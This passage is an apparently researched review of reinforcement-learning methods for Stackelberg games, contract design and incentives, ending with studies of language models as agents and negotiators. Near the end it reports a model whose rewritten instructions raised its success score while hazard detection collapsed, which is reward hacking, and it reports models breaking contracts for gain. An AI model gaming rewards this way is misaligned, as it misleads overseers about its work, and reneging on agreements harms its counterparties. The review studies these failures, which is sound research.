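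In versions where each buyer had three to six possible values, the learned rules beat the best method without messages by 0.03 to 0.06. The tolerance of 0.05 is about as large as these gains, so the buyers could still have had a substantial incentive to change their messages. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that the responses often met stricter equilibrium conditions than the one they checked.

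A second test models an online platform where two sellers set prices by Q-learning. The platform commits to a rule for which sellers to display at each pair of prices, without knowing whether the sellers' costs are high or low. It aims to maximise consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay.

| Display rule | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |
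| Best fixed price cap | 0.643 |
| Learned rule, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Learned rule, median of 25 runs | 0.743 |
| Best rule of a simple hand-designed form | 0.736 |

Five of the 25 runs did worse than the fixed cap and pulled down the mean. One of the best learned rules beat the hand-designed one because of how the sellers learn. When costs were low, the single-round game under the hand-designed rule had a unique pure equilibrium, but the sellers reached its prices in only 20 of 25 trials and settled on higher prices in the other five. Under the learned rule, they reached the same low prices in all 25 trials. This advantage may not carry over to sellers who use another learning algorithm.

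Each of these runs covered 10,000 display rules, each at two cost levels. For every combination of rule and cost level, the sellers learned until neither had changed its policy for 100,000 rounds, so one run took at least two billion rounds of simulated pricing.

### Very large populations

Simulating thousands of similar followers individually is wasteful. A mean-field model replaces them with one representative follower and a distribution $\mu$ of the population across states. The representative follower responds to the leader and to $\mu$, and $\mu$ must match the distribution that results when every follower behaves this way.

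Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, update everything in a single loop. In each iteration, the leader and follower adjust their policies by policy gradient, two critics adjust their estimates of future rewards, and the population estimate moves a little towards the follower's current state $s$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \xi\,(e_s - \mu),$$

where $e_s$ puts all the weight on $s$. The critics take the largest steps, followed by the follower, the population estimate and the leader. She therefore changes slowly enough for the rest to keep up, and no inner loop has to finish before she moves.

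Zeng and colleagues prove that the leader's strategy approaches a stationary point at a rate of $k^{-1/2}$ after $k$ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many iterations. Each iteration uses two samples, however large the population is. In simulated economies, the method found better policies than earlier methods did and converged faster.

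The proof assumes that each leader policy leads to a unique equilibrium among the followers. It also assumes "gradient alignment", which means that the leader's direct slope is a good guide to the full slope. Her update uses only the direct slope, which leaves out how the population responds to her policy. Stackelberg's firms would violate this assumption. At outputs between 1,333 and 2,000, the leader would produce less if she followed the direct slope, even though the full slope favors producing more.

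*Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, by He, Liu and Chen, also uses a mean-field model, in which a utility company sets electricity rates for a large population of households. In simulations, the learned rates could combine economic efficiency with fairness across income groups and a stable energy system.

The table compares what the methods require, guarantee and cost.

| Method | What must be available | What is guaranteed | Cost |
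|---|---|---|---|
| Follower trained in advance | Simulator with the follower's rewards; answers to queries | The best policy in the POMDP is the best commitment against this follower; no guarantee of finding it | 50,000 steps in small repeated games; about 8 million for a first leader in *Space Invaders* |
| Stackelberg POMDP with learning followers | Simulator of the game and of the followers' learning | The same, for the specified learning algorithm | At least 2 billion pricing rounds per run on the platform |
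| Implicit gradient | Derivatives of both players' utilities, or estimates of them | A stationary point, if the problem is smooth | A linear system to solve or approximate at each step |
| Stackelberg Q-value iteration | All rewards and transition probabilities | An error bound with a part that never shrinks, if an equilibrium exists | No samples; every table entry updated each round |
| Mean-field actor-critic | Simulator with both players' rewards | A stationary point, under gradient alignment | Two samples per iteration; four times as many to halve the error |

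## How well do learned contracts and incentives perform?

The guarantees for learning methods don't establish how much a learned contract will earn, so researchers test such contracts in simulations. The clearest tests use problems small enough to solve exactly, where the learned contract can be compared with the optimum, although learning is least needed on these problems. On larger problems, researchers usually compare the principal's results with those of other learning methods. The comparison is more convincing if they keep the principal's contracts fixed and train new agents against them, because the original agents may not have learned their best responses.

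### Contracts for a project with many steps

Ivanov and colleagues train a principal to offer a new contract in every state of an MDP with hidden actions. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so she makes no threats that she would later want to drop. Their algorithm is a loop:

1. Fix the principal's contracts and find the agent's best policy, including how he would respond to any other contract she might offer in the current step.
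2. Fix that policy and find the principal's best contracts.
3. Repeat until the contracts stop changing.

In the two-step problem, working costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose that a failure in the first step now ends the project, and that the principal starts by offering no payment.

| Round | What the agent expects from step 2 if step 1 succeeds | Payment for success in step 1 | Payment for success in step 2 |
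|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

In round 1 the agent expects no pay in step 2, so he needs a payment of 1 to work in step 1. In round 2 he knows that a success also gives him the chance to earn 0.1 later, so 0.9 is enough. The contract for the last step is correct after one round because nothing follows it, the one before it is correct after two, and so on back to the first step. With $T$ steps, the loop finishes in at most $T+1$ rounds. If there is no final step, the loop may never converge.

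The principal sets her payments with a linear program in each state. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that action $i$ leads to outcome $j$, and let $\bar Q_i$ be the agent's expected utility from action $i$ apart from the immediate payment, so that it includes his cost and everything he expects to earn later. To get him to take action $i$, she solves

$$\min_{t \ge 0} \sum_j q_{ij} t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij} t_j + \bar Q_i \;\ge\; \sum_j q_{kj} t_j + \bar Q_k \quad \text{for every other action } k.$$

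This is the program for a one-round contract with $\bar Q_i$ in place of $-c_i$. One neural network estimates $\bar Q_i$, and another estimates how much the principal will earn in total if she gets the agent to take each action as cheaply as possible. Both learn by Q-learning, which doesn't require a list of the rewards and transition probabilities. But the principal needs access to the agent's value estimates during training, and a real agent would have little reason to reveal them.

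Ivanov and colleagues trained a principal on three randomly generated decision trees, each with ten levels and 1,023 states. In every state the agent chooses between a free action and a costly one, and the costly one usually leads to an outcome that the principal values. They then tested the trained principal against an agent that always chose its best response. The principal came within 1–2 per cent of the optimal utility, calculated by dynamic programming, although it recommended the right action in only about 90 per cent of states. Its mistakes were probably in states that rarely come up or where the choice makes little difference.

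An exact method has to solve 2,046 linear programs with only two payments each for such a tree, which takes a laptop a few seconds at most. A single training run took at least half an hour. The test therefore supports the learner's accuracy, but a principal who knew the tree would have no reason to use the learner.

### Paying a little extra

Ivanov and colleagues prove that the principal can limit the damage from errors in the agent's estimated values by adding small payments, which they call nudging. In the two-step problem, suppose that working costs the agent 0.81 instead of the estimated 0.8. In the last step, he works only if the payment is at least 1.0125, so an extra 0.0125 corrects an error of 0.01. If working raised his chance of success only from 0.4 to 0.5, the same error would require an extra payment of 0.1. The bound on the principal's loss also grows when outcomes distinguish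 the agent's actions less well, because it divides the estimation errors by a measure of how well they do so.

The trees didn't require nudging, but a harder test, the Coin Game, did. A red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins of both colours. A coin is worth 1 to the player of the same colour and 0.2 to the other. Together the players would earn the most if each left the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take whatever they can reach. Ivanov and colleagues added a benevolent principal who advises each player what to do and pays him for complying. She can see what the players do, so this version has no hidden actions. She values a unit of the players' welfare ten times as much as a unit of payment.

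When there are two players, the principal also has to worry about which equilibrium they reach. Ivanov and colleagues show how to deal with this in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one player's payoff.

| What the principal pays | Both cooperate | He cooperates alone | He defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to each if both cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
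| The same, plus 2 to a player who cooperates alone | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With the first payment alone, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 2. When the principal offers both payments, a player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the other player does. The second payment costs the principal nothing as long as both players cooperate.

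In the Coin Game, contracts with this property would have to depend on everything the other player might do later. Ivanov and colleagues therefore used an approximation during training, where each player either follows or ignores the advice for a whole episode. They then froze the principal and trained two new players from scratch.

On a 7 × 7 grid, the new players together earned about as much as learners trained to maximise their joint reward. The principal paid out just over 30 per cent of the players' welfare, and they followed her advice in about 80–90 per cent of states. They did much worse when they received the same budget as a constant share of total welfare. With her contracts in place, neither player could find a policy much better for him than following her advice.

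On a 3 × 3 grid, the contracts looked just as good at the end of training, and only tests with new players exposed a fault. The new players fell short of the optimum. They found they could earn 5–10 per cent more by not following the advice, and the principal did no better than with the constant share. Raising her payments by 10 per cent of total welfare fixed this.

The optimum was unknown on both boards, because the learners trained to cooperate may not have reached it. If there is one coin on the board at a time, the larger board has about 220,000 arrangements of the players and the coin, and the smaller one has about 1,000. Dynamic programming could find the highest joint reward on either board, but finding the cheapest contracts that achieve it would be much harder.

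### A network for a utility that jumps

Solving the linear program above requires knowing how the agent values his actions. For one-round contracts, Wang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training a network on randomly chosen contracts and the principal's expected utility from each. They built the network to represent the jumps in that utility.

A ReLU unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then its output rises linearly. The pattern of units that are on and off shows which linear piece of the function a contract lies on. In Wang and colleagues' network, a second, smaller network takes this pattern as input and adds a constant for that piece.

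In the three-action contract example, suppose that the principal pays $t$ for outcome 3 and nothing else. Her utility is $4 - t/2$ for payments from 2 up to 3, and $6 - 5t/6$ from 3 upwards. One unit that switches on at $t = 3$ is enough to represent both pieces:

$$-\tfrac12 t - \tfrac13 \max(t-3,\,0) + b,$$

where $b$ is 4 when the unit is off and 5 when it is on, which produces the jump.

To find the best contract, the software solves a linear program on each piece and keeps the best solution. A network with 32 units, the size used in the main tests, can have more than four billion activation patterns. For networks too large to check every pattern, Wang and colleagues suggest checking only those that occur in a sample of contracts. Another method, which follows the gradient within each piece, cut the computing time for this step by 50–90 per cent but found contracts about 8 per cent worse.

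The network was tested on random problems with up to 256 actions and 100 outcomes, against exact solutions from linear programming. With 50,000 sampled contracts, it did about 28 per cent better than an ordinary ReLU network and 24 per cent better than the best contract in the sample. It came closest to the optimum when its jumps were in the right places. In most problems, it located more than 80 per cent of the true boundary points checked.

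The network's computing time hardly grew with the size of the problem, whereas the time for exact solutions rose quickly. However, a problem with 256 actions needs only 256 linear programs, so exact solutions were still easy to compute. Wang and colleagues cite contracts with combinations of actions as a reason to use deep learning, yet these tests list every action and outcome. The network's clearer advantage is that it can be trained without the agent's costs or the probabilities of outcomes. But its training data are more precise than a real principal's would be, because she would see only one random outcome each time she offered a contract and would have to offer the same contract many times to estimate her expected utility.

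### Contracts between the players

The players in a game can also write contracts themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one player proposes a rule for moving rewards between the players, and any of the others can veto it. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector transfers 1.5 to the other player. If only one defects, each now gets −1.5. Each player is then better off cooperating whatever the other does, and both are willing to sign because they get −1 instead of the −2 they would get without the contract.

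Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in any Markov game where the players see everything, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the players' total reward if the set of possible contracts is rich enough. The proposer acts as a Stackelberg leader with all the bargaining power. She can charge the others for signing until they are no better off than without a contract, so she keeps the entire gain. The result can fail if more than one player may propose contracts.

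The experiments used much simpler contracts, in which the proposer chose a single number. In one game, each player invests up to 1 unit, the total grows by 20 per cent, and all players share it equally. With eight players, an investor gets back only 0.15 of each unit he puts in, so nobody invests. A contract that fines him at least 0.85 for each unit he holds back removes his reason to do so. In Cleanup, a video game, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river, but players earn rewards only for apples. The contract sets a payment for each piece of waste a player removes.

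Ordinary reinforcement learning handled the simple games well but often failed in Cleanup and in Harvest, where players can ruin a field by picking too many apples. A player can't tell whether a contract is worth proposing until the others have learned how to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the players under randomly chosen contracts for the first 90 per cent of training. They then held the players' behaviour under contracts fixed and trained them to propose and accept contracts. This resembles training a follower before the leader starts to learn.

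With this change, the players usually earned at least as much in the complex games as a single controller trained to maximise their total reward, and far more in several games with four or eight players. A controller can copy anything that separate players do, so where it scored lower, it had missed the optimum. Nobody knows how close the contracts came to the optimum. The scores also come from players who had trained together, and the researchers had designed each type of contract by hand for its game.

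### Choosing recruits and a tax

In another version of Cleanup, the principal also decides how many cleaners to hire. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park et al., 2026) starts with five harvesters that only pick apples. The principal can hire up to five cleaners and pay them by taxing the harvesters. The harvesters must end up no worse off than before, and the cleaners must at least cover their costs.

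Evaluating a contract requires training all the harvesters and cleaners under it from scratch. If the tax varied in steps of one percentage point, there would be about 500 contracts, far too many to evaluate this way. The search therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next contract to try. It picks a contract that looks profitable, likely to be acceptable, or both, and whose result should be especially informative.

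The best contract it found recruits five cleaners and sets a tax of 4 per cent. Each harvester then earns about 50, compared with 30 without any cleaners, and each cleaner earns 0.28 after costs. So the principal pays the cleaners almost the least they would accept to clean the river.

In a longer version of the paper, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2024) also tested the search on an artificial problem where they had assigned a value to every contract, so they knew the best one. After 20 trials, the search was 375 short of the optimum on average, compared with 450 for the closest of three rival methods. The margins of error were 233 and 373, so five runs of each method were too few to show which was better.

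The longer version also shows how the agents' training can distort the search. Under a tax of 99 per cent, the harvesters kept so little of what they picked that they learned slowly. With a single cleaner, total rewards were still rising when training ended after 35,000 episodes. A search that stops training after a fixed number of episodes can therefore reject a contract under which agents learn slowly but would eventually do well.

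### Fairness and greed

A principal may also care how evenly the rewards are spread. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies this in a Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid. One player's coins are worth 1.25 times the normal amount and the other's 0.75 times, but the principal can't see these types. She offers both players the same share of what they collect, and can change that share at every step. A player who rejects the offer stays where he is. The principal and both players learn at the same time.

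The table shows the average results of three training runs. Equality is 1 if everyone ends up with the same wealth, and the totals include the principal's own.

| Principal | Equality | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the players keep everything | 0.95 | 45.7 | 18.3 |
| Maximises her own profit | 0.64 | 8.6 | −0.3 |
| Always pays two thirds | 0.95 | 44.9 | 11.0 |
| Also values the players' total output | 0.87 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
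| Also penalises differences in wealth | 0.99 | 45.3 | 14.7 |

The selfish principal did poorly even at maximizing her own profit. The total was 8.6 and the poorest party had −0.3, so she can't have earned more than about 9.2. She would have earned about 15 by always paying two thirds. A learning principal can always raise her profit for a while by cutting the players' share, because they take time to start rejecting her offers. Tłuczek and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the principal learn more slowly than the players, but that wasn't enough in these runs.

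Of the principals that learned, the one that penalised inequality did best. But the fixed rule produced almost the same total wealth without any learning, so the benefit of adjusting the share was a more even distribution. Tłuczek and colleagues didn't report the best possible contract or test the trained principal on new players.

They also report the product of equality and total wealth, a measure from the AI Economist. In that project, which began in 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained a simulated government to set income taxes while its taxpayers learned how to respond. The learned taxes gave a 16 per cent better trade-off between equality and productivity than the other policies they tried, including a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. As in the Coin Game, the optimum was unknown, so the learned policy could only be compared with other policies. A small difference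 in this measure can also mean a large one for some players. The fixed rule scores 42.5 and the principal who penalises inequality scores 45.0, which is 6 per cent more, but the poorest party has a third more under that principal.

### Two principals and one agent

Learning principals may also compete for the same agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (Qi, 2024) simulates two principals and one agent, all of whom use Q-learning. Each principal runs a project and keeps a share of its output, which Qi calls a tax. The agent divides his effort between the two projects.

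With one principal, the optimal tax is easy to work out. An effort of $e$ produces output $e$ and lowers the agent's payoff by $e^2$, so at a tax of $p$ the agent chooses $e = (1-p)/2$. The principal's revenue is then $p(1-p)/2$, which is highest at a tax of 50 per cent.

When two principals each cared only about their own profit, both ended up charging the lowest positive tax. The agent puts his effort wherever the tax is lower, so each principal has a reason to undercut the other. When the principals split their combined profit equally, they settled on higher taxes and left the agent with less. Qi describes this as collusion that emerges without communication.

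But the experiment gave each principal half of the other's profit, so the two had the same interests as a single principal and neither gained by undercutting. When the principals were true rivals, they competed as hard as they could, so the results don't show that rival learners would collude by themselves.

### Language models as agents

The agents in these studies learned their behaviour from the rewards in the game. A language model already has tendencies from its earlier training, so a contract that would be optimal for a rational agent may not suit it.

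Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests this with a simple choice. A model can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost $k$ to uncover a hazard that threatens its partner. If it uncovers the hazard, the team earns 1, of which the model gets a share $\alpha$. A model that maximises its own payoff should help only if

$$\alpha \ge 0.35 + k.$$

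At a cost of 0.10, for example, it needs a share of at least 45 per cent. Each model made 3,015 decisions with different shares and costs, while a script played the partner. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at almost exactly the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Other models didn't follow the prediction. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, although it always answered correctly when asked which choice had the higher payoff. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. A principal who assumed best responses would therefore have overpaid it, but she couldn't have relied on its generosity either. When two copies of Fable 5 played the full game without a script, they uncovered hazards only 6 per cent of the time at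 a cost of 0.15, though both would have earned more by helping each other.

Malenfant also shows how a model can earn a reward for good outcomes without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the team's score. The team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the share of hazards it uncovered fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In this version of the game, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. With the same instructions, the success rate fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one. A principal who rewarded only success would have had no warning of this weakness until conditions changed.

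*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend on a task, and a principal that pays the agent a share of the result. The paper derives the best linear contract mathematically, with costs and accuracies based on two sets of test questions. Bandit algorithms, which are simpler learners that find by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, moved towards this solution in both roles.

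### Language models that write contracts

Contracts help language models cooperate when the rules enforce them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting models to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Without any of these, recent models consistently defected in a single round. Contracts for payments between the players worked best, along with third parties that chose actions on the players' behalf. Repeating the game was much less effective when the models kept meeting new partners.

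The models are worse at working out the terms themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), the models wrote their own contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to more formal ones, and did poorly when the players were in unequal positions. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) compares models with a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. The models negotiated contracts with lower utility than the rule did, and left out useful conditions that ordinary language would have let them include. They also broke their contracts when doing so benefited them.

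In Christoffersen and colleagues' work, players couldn't break a contract because signing it automatically changed their rewards. A language model that has only promised to do something can still back out, and so can its partner. This creates what economists call a hold-up problem. If one side has to invest before a deal is complete, the other can demand better terms once the money is spent, so a side that expects this will invest too little.

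One remedy is an option contract, which gives one side the right to trade later on terms fixed in advance. In an experiment with people, such an option raised investment even though both sides could renegotiate it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave the same kind of option to two language models told to maximise profit, but the option failed to protect the investment.
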